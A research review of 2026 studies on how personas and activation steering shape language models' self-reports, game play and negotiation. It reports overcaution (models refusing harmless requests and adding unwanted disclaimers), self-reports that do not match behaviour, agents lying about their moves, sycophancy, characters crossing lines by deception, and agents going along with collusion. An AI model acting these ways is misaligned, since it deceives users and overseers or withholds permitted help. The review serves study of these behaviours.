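In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a model's answers about its character change. They measured the Dark Triad, three traits linked to callous or manipulative behavior: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation for personal gain), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and lack of empathy). Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered about 1,000 multiple-choice questions per trait. Each question described a situation and offered two responses that fit the trait and two that did not.

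The baseline prompt said that the answers were private and that none were right or wrong. The other prompts described a setting in which making a certain impression would help, but did not tell the model how to answer. In one "fake good" setting, the model was applying for a job at a psychological treatment centre. In one "fake bad" setting, it was applying to lead a restructuring that would hurt employees. Two more settings involved a court.

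Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism in the "fake good" settings and higher when applying for the restructuring job. The court settings had smaller effects, and psychopathy scores changed less consistently. When Popa and colleagues explicitly told the models to "project a ruthless strategic profile" for the restructuring job, most scored more than 70 percentage points higher on both Machiavellianism and narcissism. With explicit instructions, 37 to 61 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were missing or filtered out, particularly when it had to feign impairment for a court, but its remaining answers showed some of the largest increases.

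A questionnaire is therefore a poor way to check that a model has adopted a persona. The "ruthless" instruction is a short persona, and the models would easily have passed such a check. The study did not test behaviour, so they may also have acted ruthlessly. But even a job description changed the scores, so they depend on the situation as well as on any character in the prompt. GPT-5.4's SVO score was similarly unstable in the tests by Saponara and colleagues.

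*THEATRON* (2026), a benchmark in which models with personas trade in a simulated market, tests actions instead. Behaviour with a persona must differ from the baseline by more than chance variation, repeated runs of one persona must agree, and different personas must act differently. The actions must also lean in the direction the persona suggests, and the model must keep responding to events instead of repeating one action. In Sakai and colleagues' games, a persona with minimum agreeableness clearly changed GPT-4o's play, but the model defected in every round against every opponent. This shows very little of a disagreeable character and might fail the last of these tests.

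### Did the persona name the behaviour?

Han and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, so the choice of model cannot explain the whole difference between their results and those from games. The wording of the personas may explain the difference, because agreeable personas often come close to naming both the cooperative move in a game and the answers to the Big Five Inventory. That would help explain why the self-ratings changed so much.

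By contrast, the words "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented" don't indicate how many cards to turn over, because a disciplined player might stop early and a persistent one might carry on. The prompt also told the model to maximise its points, and the best number of cards to turn over for that depends on the cards, not on the player's character.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from the investigation games of Wang and colleagues, where a persona's effect carried over poorly between stories once its text no longer named an available action. Within a story, personas could have large effects, and in the disease investigation Llama 3.1 70B's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the persona. But a classifier trained to recognise ten personas from behaviour in one story identified only 10.4 per cent correctly in another, where guessing would get 10 per cent. Those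 stories all offered the same kinds of action. A questionnaire and a card game have far less in common, so there is little reason to expect a persona's effect on one to carry over to the other.

The explanation works less well for sycophancy, because "agreeable" in its everyday sense means willing to agree. A model that simply followed the word should have sided with the user. However, the prompt also included a request for the more ethical answer, which may have taken priority.

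### Are the tasks weak signs of the trait?

In a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, most of the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) point out that even in people, broad traits seldom correlate with a specific behaviour above about 0.20. They therefore asked 11 models about the specific behaviour, for instance whether they intended to turn cards over carefully in a card game. The table gives the correlations between the models' answers and their behaviour, and between each model's behaviour in one arrangement and its behaviour in the other.

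| Task | Questions and task in the same conversation | Questions and task in separate conversations | Match between behaviour in the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, the specific questions predicted honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking about as well as people's intentions predict their behaviour. The most predictive Big Five traits had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07. This supports the view that Han and colleagues' first study used too broad a measure.

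But the link for sycophancy disappeared when the task was given in a new conversation. The prompt no longer included the model's earlier answers, which had apparently worked as a kind of instruction. Qwen 235B, the best performer in the first study, fell from an average correlation of 0.72 to −0.14. Kocielnik and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 30 varied personas. These generally made the models' self-reports more consistent between conversations, but the correlation for sycophancy rose only to 0.09. With or without personas, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B showed a clear overall link between self-report and behaviour in separate conversations.

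*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) makes it harder to blame the gap solely on questionnaires written for people, which may ask models about the wrong things. It used a questionnaire about habits that vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. On average, the models' self-ratings correlated at only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of their responses. The correlation was 0.40 for wordiness but −0.14 for caution, even though people rated caution most reliably. The study covered 25 models and used no personas, so it is not a precise test of persona effects.

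The contrast with games also can't be explained by saying that the other tasks are a weak sign of the trait. Thielmann and colleagues found that agreeableness barely predicts people's cooperation in social dilemmas, so these games are a weak sign of it too. Yet low-agreeableness personas changed models' play a great deal. The models seem to have responded to the description itself, since they did not reproduce the weak link between trait and behaviour found in people.

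### Does training hold some behaviour in place?

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 books and scripts partway through and had six models play the characters from there. In interviews during the story, the characters described their own traits and relationships accurately, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100. At each of 3,846 decisions, the researchers also removed the persona, leaving only the character's name, location and factual memories, and recorded what the model did instead. A judge model rated how hard the character pushed, on a five-step scale from giving way to crossing a line, for example by force or deception.

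A model can seem to play a role faithfully because the role mostly fits what the model would have done anyway. In about three-quarters of the decisions, the persona already allowed the model's default choice. The persona demonstrably changed the rating in fewer than one in five. A character's interview score did not predict how much its persona changed its choices.

There was also some sign of resistance to the persona, which is distinct from that overlap. In about one decision in six, the default was to hold back where the persona would have pressed on. But in five of the six models, when a persona called for crossing a line, the character did so about four times in five. Training seems to have made the characters more cautious without preventing them from acting badly.

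In the last column of Kocielnik and colleagues' table, social bias hardly changed between conversations, which suggests that training has largely set its level. When a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, it even tended to make more stereotyped associations. Sycophancy, however, changed with what else was in the conversation. It is therefore hard to argue that training holds it in place, so the weak effect of the agreeable persona probably has another cause.

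Training also shapes what models write about themselves. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 22 models' self-ratings with known failures, and notes that sycophancy is hard to reconcile with their claims to be kind. It treats the ratings as products of the same training that shapes behaviour, not as neutral measurements of character. If so, training could teach a model to describe itself as kind and careful without making it act equally kind and careful.

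### A kind persona on an already kind model

The choice of comparison probably matters at least as much as these three explanations. Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with models that training had already made agreeable. They did not include a disagreeable persona, the kind that had the largest effects in games.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Thirteen small open models played them while users stated opinions and asked for agreement. In nine models, the more agreeable personas were significantly more sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest of the thirteen, the more agreeable personas were less sycophantic.

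In all nine of those models, however, the average persona was less sycophantic than the baseline. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 out of 1 without a persona and only 0.05 on average with one. Comparing agreeable personas with disagreeable ones would show a strong effect in this model, but comparing them with the baseline could show no increase. The size of the drop is uncertain because Shah and colleagues detected agreement partly by matching keywords, which may miss agreement that a character expresses in an unusual way.

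Researchers could test this directly by giving the same models both agreeable and disagreeable personas, then running the prisoner's dilemma and the sycophancy task with each. They could also vary whether the persona names the behaviour.

### Stated reasons and moves

A model's words and actions can also differ within a single game. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored moves, stated reasons and messages separately in 24 games, without assigning personas. In the hardest group of games, those with hidden information and persuasion, GPT-5 pro scored 92 for its reasoning, 82 for its moves and 67 for its messages. The 50 human players were much more consistent across the three. Some models also made cooperative moves while giving opportunistic reasons, which a cooperation rate alone would not reveal. But another language model scored the reasons and messages, so part of the mismatch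 could come from the scoring.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) uses poker to locate more exactly the gap between what a model describes and what it does. Its agents, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, reliably carried out the decisions they stated, but those decisions followed less reliably from their own reasoning. If the same is true of personas, a model could reason in character, choose a move the character would not, and then carry it out as announced.

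## Does steering a model from the inside work better than instructing it?

Steering a model from the inside does not generally work better than instructing it. Steering can make a model far more generous or cooperative without a persona in its prompt, and it allows finer adjustments than most prompts do. But a prompt that explicitly tells the model how to decide tends to have a larger effect, and strong steering can make the model's text incoherent. Few studies compare the two methods in the same game.

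### How activation steering works

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, uses 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 32 layers. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs, without changing the prompt or retraining the model.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used a typical version to make Qwen 2.5-7B more altruistic. First, the model answered 50 moral dilemmas, sometimes with a prompt that encouraged altruism and sometimes with one that encouraged self-interest. They recorded the activations for both kinds of answer and subtracted the average selfish activations from the average altruistic ones. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that points from selfish answers towards altruistic ones. They then dropped those prompts and added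 a multiple of the direction at one layer while the model played games:

steered activations = original activations + β × direction

A positive β pushes the model towards altruism, and a negative β pushes it away.

Researchers hope that steering a model from the inside can distinguish its disposition from its obedience to the words of a prompt. A steered player gets no instruction to be kind, so it can't be cooperating just because it was told to. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, argues that prompts mix style, content and persona, so their effects are hard to separate or to reproduce with different wording.

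However, the direction usually comes from prompts that do contain such instructions. It is the difference between two sets of activations, so it includes everything that changed with the prompts. That could be a disposition, the meaning of the word "selfish", or the state of following an order to be selfish. Adding the direction may then have much the same effect as the original instruction, even though the instruction no longer appears in the text.

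One way to avoid this is to build the direction from the model's choices. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a study of collusion, found that a direction built from differently framed prompts did not change whether agents went along with the collusion. Using the agents' own decisions to build the direction raised the chance of going along by 14 percentage points more than random directions did.

### Agreeable prisoners

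Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, steered each of the Big Five traits up and down in Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. They built the steering directions from prompts that set the model's personality to "100%" or "0%" of a trait, and chose a strength meant to maximise the effect.

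The steered model then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs in years of prison, so lower numbers were better. Each player served 1 year if both cooperated and 3 years if both defected. If only one defected, the defector went free and the cooperator served 5 years.

The steered model played in three setups. In the first, the opponent was a script that always cooperated, always defected or chose at random. In the second, the players also announced their next moves. In the third, the opponent was another steered model. The table gives the median results for agreeableness in the first two setups.

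| Measure | Baseline | Steered towards agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability: cooperates with a constant defector | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Forgiveness: cooperates when a random opponent returns to cooperation | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Retaliation: defects in response to a random opponent's defection | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Lies about its next move to an altruistic opponent | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Lies about its next move to a selfish opponent | 0.70 | 0.10 |

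Against a constant defector, each cooperative move adds 2 years to a player's sentence. A player that cooperates at a rate of 0.44 would serve about 39 years over ten rounds, compared with 30 for one that always defects. Steering towards agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness also reduced the median defection rate against a constant cooperator to zero.

In the second setup, the opponent announced a random move, the steered model announced its own, and the opponent could then change its mind. Under the rules Ong and colleagues describe, the altruistic opponent always made whatever move the model had announced, and the selfish one always defected. Lying therefore helped only against the altruistic opponent, which would cooperate if the model promised to, letting the model defect and go free. The unsteered model often lied to both. In one sample, it promised cooperation and described the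 promise as a "bluff".

Steering towards conscientiousness also reduced lying, to 0.10 against the altruist and 0.20 against the selfish opponent. Ong and colleagues conclude that the two traits promote honesty whoever the opponent is. But a player that writes "cooperate" for both its message and its move never lies, even if honesty isn't its reason. A steered player that planned to defect and said so would be better evidence of honesty, and the lying rates don't show how often that happened.

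In the third setup, two agreeable players together served 60 per cent fewer years than two unsteered players. This is close to the maximum possible reduction of 67 per cent, which would require going from constant mutual defection to constant mutual cooperation. Yet agreeable and conscientious players did worst individually, measured by the difference between their own sentence and their opponent's. Two equally agreeable players should receive similar sentences, so the losses must come mainly from games against less cooperative opponents.

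The similar results for agreeableness and conscientiousness may reflect a single effect. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues in which the steering directions for the Big Five were not independent. If the same is true in Mistral-Nemo, pushing one trait up could push up the other.

### Generous words and generous choices

Sun and Zhang tested their altruism direction in six single-round games. In the dictator game, Qwen gave away $15 out of $100 on average at baseline and $55 at β = 3. With steering, it also offered more in the ultimatum game, cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma, and paid more compensation in an "apology" game, in which it had previously cost the other player $100.

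Steering away from altruism had less effect. Qwen became slightly more selfish as β fell to −2, but its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again below that. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the opposite of altruism inside the model. Qwen may also have been fairly selfish by default, since it answered much the same without a persona as with a selfish one.

The explanations changed along with the choices, but not always by the same amount. In the apology game, GPT-4.1-mini's altruism ratings for the answers tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, while the compensation rose by only 50%.

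Steering with a second direction, for forgiveness, moved the model's explanations and its behaviour in opposite directions in some games. In one trust game, the money a player sends is tripled and the recipient decides how much to return. The model was playing with a recipient who had betrayed it before. With more forgiveness steering, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and received higher forgiveness ratings, but it sent less money, often around $30. At baseline, it had tended to sympathise with the other player and consider what it could gain by investing. Someone who read only the model's explanations would have concluded that the steering worked. Sun and Zhang found similar reversals in games about punishment and choosing a partner.

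They also built directions for what the model expected of others. In rewritten games, Qwen predicted how much another player would give it or whether that player would forgive it. The expectation directions changed these predictions more than the directions for Qwen's own altruism and forgiveness did, so the model seems to represent its own generosity and other players' generosity partly separately. If that holds in actual play, it might be possible to make an agent generous without making it naive about its partners, which could have helped the agreeable players in Ong and colleagues' study.

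### Which internal features change giving?

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that affect its choices in the dictator game. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activations down into many features that often have a recognisable meaning.

The researchers started with two prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish". The model gave away 49.1 per cent of the money with the first and 22.1 per cent with the second, compared with 46.4 per cent at baseline. To avoid relying on one pair of words, they added eight variations of the pair with different sums, task wordings and synonyms. From more than 8 million features, they kept only those that differed in the same direction in all nine pairs, then selected the 2,048 with the largest differences.

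Next, they swapped the values of these features between the two conditions without changing the prompts. Giving moved strongly towards the level of the other condition. Most of the effect came from 328 features that were more active in multi-step reasoning tasks than in tasks about associations, sentiment or stereotypes. With the generous prompt, replacing only these features with their "selfish" values cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, over a third of the gap between the two personas. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen features from the rest of the set cut it by 0.6 points.

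Zhang and colleagues combined 655 of the features into a steering direction and used it with no persona in the prompt. Giving in the dictator game moved towards an equal split or towards zero, depending on the sign of the steering. The same direction also worked in games that had not been used to build it. In a trust game, the model invested 16.4 per cent of its money at baseline, 43.2 per cent with positive steering and 2.8 per cent with negative steering. Contributions in a public goods game moved the same way.

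This is good evidence that the features affect social choices, but "altruism" may be the wrong name for them. The word "generous" raised the baseline by less than 3 points, while "selfish" lowered it by 24, so the contrast that defined the features was mostly about selfishness. Positive steering also raised the smallest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game. An altruist would accept a small offer, since refusing it costs the other player money too. A preference for equal splits fits both results better.

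As a check, Zhang and colleagues applied the direction to three short arithmetic puzzles, and the answers hardly changed, so the direction doesn't shift every number the model writes. But each puzzle has one correct answer, which may have made those numbers harder to shift than the size of a gift.

### Strength and fine control

The clearest comparison of steering and prompting comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*. They tried to give Llama3 8B four preferences in 240 dictator games. One prompt only named the persona, and a stronger one also described how such a person decides. The scores measure how closely the model's choices followed each preference.

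| Preference | Baseline | Steering with one direction | Prompt names the persona | Prompt also states the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Averse to unequal payoffs | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Self-interested | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Concerned with total welfare | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

On average, steering with one direction scored 0.51, about the same as naming the persona (0.53) and well below stating the rule (0.73). Wang and colleagues' method, which picks the direction that best suits each input, reached 0.55. They treat the strongest prompt, the one that states the rule, as an artificial upper limit because it gives the model the decision rule. That is reasonable for studying dispositions, but someone who only wants an agent to follow a rule can state it. Steering also did much better than this prompt on self-interest, so the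 prompt isn't a true upper limit.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) offers a possible reason why steering often falls short. A prompt strongly changes the activations of some tokens and barely affects others, and common steering methods don't reproduce this pattern. When a prompt and steering conflict, the prompt seems to have the stronger effect. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode steering on the Big Five traits.

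In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion more favourable to steering. In dictator-style games, steering reliably made open models more self-interested, while personas had a more limited effect. But their personas described people by demographic or social characteristics, which give a model much less guidance on how to divide money than the word "selfish" does.

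Steering's main advantage may be fine control. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a choice between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of a larger prize or nothing. At baseline, it started to gamble when the prize reached about 125 tokens. A "barely risky" persona changed nothing, while a "slightly risky" one made it gamble for a prize of only 20 to 25 tokens. By steering with a direction built from the model's own choices, the researchers could set the prize at which it started to gamble anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens.

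This kind of control could help a model give another player's payoff an intermediate weight, which models do poorly when a prompt describes the weight, but the gamble involved no other player. In the ultimatum game, a prompt with worked examples also let Fan and colleagues move the model's acceptance threshold gradually, from about 10 to 40 tokens. They count accepting a low offer as altruistic, although a purely selfish player would accept it too. Zhang and colleagues' "generous" direction made the model demand more instead.

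### Side effects and transfer between games

Strong steering often damages the text. When Sun and Zhang pushed β beyond about 3 in either direction, Qwen's reasons stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Fan and colleagues also warn that boosting one feature too far can activate unrelated ones. Personas can also distort play, but they don't usually make a model incoherent.

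In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) raised Llama-3-8B's probability of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma from 39 to 97 per cent by adding a cooperation direction to its activations, but the text had already begun to break down at lower strengths. They then tried a gentler method, fixing the activations' component along that direction at one layer and only for the last token of the prompt. This let them vary the probability between 0 and 92.5 per cent while the text stayed fluent.

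The "cooperation" direction transferred less well to other games than the one from the dictator game. In a stag hunt, both players do best by hunting stag together, but hunting hare is safer. The direction made the model more likely to choose hare, and it gave little control in two other games, so a direction's name is a poor guide to what it will do in another game. Repeating the extraction with new prompts produced a direction almost unrelated to the original, and fixing the component along the new one hardly affected the model's choice.

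The option names matter too. Three larger models always cooperated when the options were "Cooperate" and "Defect". When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the options "Circle" and "Square" and removed other signs of the original game, the models cooperated only 36 to 52 per cent of the time. Ong and colleagues used the original names, so the word "cooperate" may partly explain why their agreeable players cooperated.

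None of these studies compares a steered trait with the same trait given as an ordinary persona in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Sakai and colleagues' agreeable GPT-4o and Ong and colleagues' agreeable Mistral-Nemo both cooperated more with defectors, but the models and prompts were too different to tell which method had more effect. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how their one-word personas played the other games, so it isn't clear that their steering direction transfers better than the word "generous" would. For bargaining, *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) compares steering with a prompt, but it measures features of the conversation, such as apologies and indirect requests, not prices or deals.

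## Which personalities get better deals in negotiation?

Competitive personas tend to get better terms in the deals they make, while warm and agreeable ones tend to make more deals. Which kind earns more overall depends largely on how often negotiations fail.

### Four outcomes

Researchers measure whether the two sides reach a deal, how large the total gain is, how they split it, and how the other side feels afterwards. A persona can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

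Suppose an item costs a seller 40 to make and is worth 60 to buyers. A tough seller gets 57 on average but closes 40 per cent of its negotiations. A friendly seller gets 49 and closes 90 per cent. The tough seller earns 17 per sale and the friendly one 9, but over 100 negotiations the tough seller earns 680 and the friendly one 810. The tough seller would have to close about 48 per cent of its negotiations to earn as much as the friendly one.

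When the only issue is price, every sale of this item produces the same total gain of 20. With several issues, some deals can produce a larger total than others. In one game from *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, two players divide ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. One player values an apple at $1, a banana at $2 and a crepe at $3. The other values an apple at $3, a banana at $2 and a crepe at $1. If they split everything equally, each gets $30 worth, but if each takes all of its favourite item and they split the bananas, each gets $40 worth.

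Researchers often measure negotiators' feelings with a survey that Jared Curhan and co-authors wrote for people in 2006. Its 16 questions cover the outcome, the process, the relationship and how negotiators feel about themselves. Language models can fill it in too, but their answers are not evidence that they feel anything.

### Early results from 2024

In *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?*, Huang and Hadfi (2024) had GPT-4 agents haggle over 60 products from online classified ads in 1,499 conversations. They gave every buyer and seller a random level of each Big Five trait, using adjectives such as "generous" or "stingy", sometimes with "very" or "a bit" in front.

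Agreeableness had the largest effect, especially on sellers. Its correlation was −0.262 with a seller's own gain and only 0.052 with the chance of a deal, so agreeable sellers gave up a fair amount on price and made very few extra sales. For buyers, the correlations were −0.056 and 0.065. Conscientious sellers conceded less and gained slightly more.

Agreeable sellers also had higher "joint utility", which is the product of the two sides' gains. Huang and Hadfi interpret this as a benefit to both sides, but the product is highest when the price is in the middle. Among completed sales, a higher score therefore means a more even split rather than a larger total.

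*LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* tested GPT-4-turbo with ten personas, each high or low on one trait. Every persona played every other persona and itself, in 1,000 games about splitting $100 and 500 games with the apples, bananas and crepes. Players who did not agree within six rounds got nothing.

Players reached a deal in only 64.3 per cent of the $100 games. Agreeable personas earned the most on average because they reached the most deals. Among games that ended in a deal, however, personas low in agreeableness or openness earned the most. In deals with the highly agreeable persona, the disagreeable one averaged $67 when it made the first offer and $59 when it moved second, but it never reached a deal with another disagreeable player. The agreeable persona's prompt included "yields under conflict", so it is not surprising that others could exploit it.

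In the games with three goods, the agreement rate rose to 89.0 per cent and the disagreeable persona lost most of its advantage. Highly agreeable players earned nearly as much per deal as disagreeable ones because they were good at finding trades that helped both sides. However, the prompts told each player what the other valued, which makes such trades easier to find than in most real negotiations.

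Players also turned down offers when it cost them money. Of the 130 three-goods games that reached the final round, 64 ended with a player refusing the last offer, although refusing left both players with nothing. A tough persona is riskier against such opponents than against ones who accept anything above zero.

*AgreeMate* (Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally, 2024), a university course project, compared aggressive, fair and passive hagglers, all run by the small model Llama 3.2 3B. Aggressive buyers reached a deal with fair sellers in 85 per cent of negotiations, while pairs of passive hagglers did so in only 64 per cent. Passive agents tended to share information and avoid naming a counter-price, so being accommodating did not necessarily help them close a deal.

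These figures are not very reliable. Each pairing was supposed to have 30 negotiations, but a rate of exactly 85 per cent is impossible with 30 results. The paper's text describes a different pairing, aggressive buyers with passive sellers, as the most successful, but its table gives that pairing 72 per cent. The model also haggled poorly. In one sample, an aggressive seller said it did not want to go below $9, the buyer offered $9.50, and the seller then asked for $10, and they never made a deal.

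### Seven personas and one price

The 2025 study *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* tested seven personas, including a control with no assigned personality, in 1,737 negotiations. The six models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The item cost the seller 40, and the buyer could pay up to 60. In the table, a larger difference between the two prices means the persona did better overall.

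| Persona | Average price when selling | Average price when buying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 55.96 | 46.38 | 9.58 |
| Cunning | 55.08 | 47.04 | 8.04 |
| Selfish | 51.57 | 49.04 | 2.53 |
| Desperate | 47.50 | 46.74 | 0.76 |
| Control | 47.54 | 50.99 | −3.45 |
| Cooperative | 43.88 | 52.39 | −8.51 |
| Altruistic | 43.63 | 52.33 | −8.70 |

The competitive persona got the best average price as both seller and buyer. The cunning one came second when selling and third when buying, just behind the desperate one. The cooperative and altruistic personas did worst in both roles. Tough sellers got their best prices from altruistic and cooperative buyers, so their advantage depends partly on having soft opponents.

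The scoring counted failed negotiations as draws rather than losses, which could have favoured tough personas. This hardly matters, because fewer than 6 per cent of negotiations were draws. Even if every draw were a failed negotiation that earned nothing, competitive sellers would have made about 15 per negotiation and altruistic sellers about 3.

The desperate persona, which exaggerated its need in order to win concessions, helped buyers almost as much as the competitive one but did not help sellers. The prompt's wording may explain the difference. In the paper's sample negotiation, the desperate seller's prompt told it to beg in order to lower the amount it had to spend, which makes sense only for a buyer. If other desperate sellers had the same text, the test was unfair to them.

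The choice of model mattered about as much as the persona. A seller won if it sold for more than 50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 68 per cent of its negotiations as seller, while Gemini 1.5 Flash won only 5 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average selling price was 40.07, so it must have made some sales below cost.

### Concessions without a deal

In the 2026 study *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, an agent with a persona played a buyer who wanted a full refund. The seller, which had no persona, wanted the buyer to withdraw a bad review. By the last turns, highly agreeable buyers had given up more than 40 per cent of the refund, while disagreeable buyers and highly neurotic buyers had each given up less than 10 per cent.

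These concessions rarely led to an agreement. Highly agreeable buyers settled in 20 per cent of negotiations and disagreeable ones in none. All the reported rates are multiples of 10, which suggests about ten negotiations per persona. The gap may therefore be just two settlements and could easily be chance. The difference in concessions is more informative, because agreeable buyers offered to accept much less even though most of them got no settlement.

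The same personas reached agreement much more often when they shared a goal. In a task about which artworks to save from a fire, highly agreeable agents reached a consensus with their partner 90 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for disagreeable ones. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), which simulated other disputes between buyers and sellers, more agreeable GPT-4 agents scored lower in both roles.

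### Does personality protect a buyer from a high opening price?

An opening price can pull the final price towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) tested whether a buyer's personality changes this effect. In one condition, the prompt told sellers to start above their target price. The researchers ran 322 negotiations per condition, with random Big Five profiles for both sides.

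Buyers scored 1 for paying their target price and 0 for paying the most they should accept, a limit the models never saw. When the seller opened high, GPT-4o buyers' average score fell from −0.04 to −0.41. In all six models that played buyers, the size of the fall in score was only weakly correlated with each of the buyer's five personality traits (from −0.10 to 0.10), and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

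Personality may still affect price. The study compared each buyer's results with and without a high opening offer from the seller, so if agreeable buyers paid $20 more in both conditions, the extra $20 would cancel out. The study found only that no trait made buyers noticeably more or less vulnerable to a high opening offer. With 322 negotiations, the test would also have missed any correlation weaker than about 0.11.

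Reasoning before answering helped. When buyers knew about the seller's tactic, the average fall was 0.20 for o1, a reasoning model, and 0.32 for GPT-4o.

In 32 of the 50 pairs of GPT-4o negotiations that the researchers read, the buyer reported more satisfaction in the survey when the seller opened high, even though the agreed price was higher. In one pair, over an apartment, the buyer paid $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550 and $2,450 when the seller opened at $2,750. Yet the buyer rated the process and the relationship higher after the more expensive deal, possibly because it had talked the seller down from a higher starting point.

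### A competition for negotiation prompts

The largest body of evidence comes from *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), which reports a competition modelled on Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments of the 1980s. The 253 entrants came from more than 50 countries and had varying experience of negotiation and AI. Each wrote a prompt telling an agent how to negotiate, and could test and revise it on practice cases, including a negotiation between a landlord and a tenant. The organisers warned entrants not to tailor their prompts too closely to those cases.

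In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other agent, in about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and could walk away. In one case, they negotiated the price of a chair. In the other two, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate, over several issues with room for trades. Prizes depended on the agents' own gains, the total gains, how the other side rated the negotiation and how quickly they agreed.

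Vaccaro and colleagues then had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised warmth and, separately, dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and understanding the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive and competitive and focusing on one's own interests. One of the researchers rated some of the prompts to check the scores.

The table converts their estimates for the multi-issue cases into the change associated with a score 50 points higher. A deal was worth roughly 1,800 points to an agent. "No clear change" means the estimate was not statistically significant.

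| Outcome | 50 points more warmth | 50 points more dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a deal | About 42% higher | No clear change |
| Own points, all negotiations | +130 | No clear change |
| Own points, deals only | −30 | +21 |
| Total points, all negotiations | +274 | No clear change |
| Total points, deals only | No clear change | −6 |
| Other side's rating, all negotiations | +0.3 | No clear change |
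| Other side's rating, deals only | No clear change | No clear change |

Warm agents earned more because they made more deals, even though they got slightly less from each one. Dominant agents got slightly more from each deal, but their overall earnings were not clearly higher.

The last two rows suggest that the other side rated warm agents higher mainly because the negotiation had ended in a deal. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth made almost no difference to the rating. The raters were AI agents, and people might respond more to warmth. But people and agents gave fairly similar ratings, with a correlation of 0.54.

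In the chair case, warmer agents again reached more deals, and 50 extra points of warmth raised the odds of a deal by about 49 per cent. But neither warmth nor dominance was clearly linked to how much the agent gained, whether or not the analysis included failed negotiations. The pattern reported in the paper's summary, that warm agents claimed less per deal and dominant ones more, was clear only in the cases with several issues.

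These links are also weak. Together, the two scores explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in gains and ratings. Individual results also depended on the opponent and the role, so some of the remaining variation is unrelated to the prompt.

*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) summarises the study's 2026 version, which covers more than 180,000 negotiations. Its conclusions were similar. Warmth was linked to better results on all the main measures, and dominance was especially useful for claiming a larger share.

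### The prompts were not randomly assigned

The entrants chose what to write, so these results are correlations. People who wrote warm prompts may also have known more about negotiation or included better advice on other matters in their prompts. The competition's 120,000 negotiations do not solve this problem, because they used only 253 prompts.

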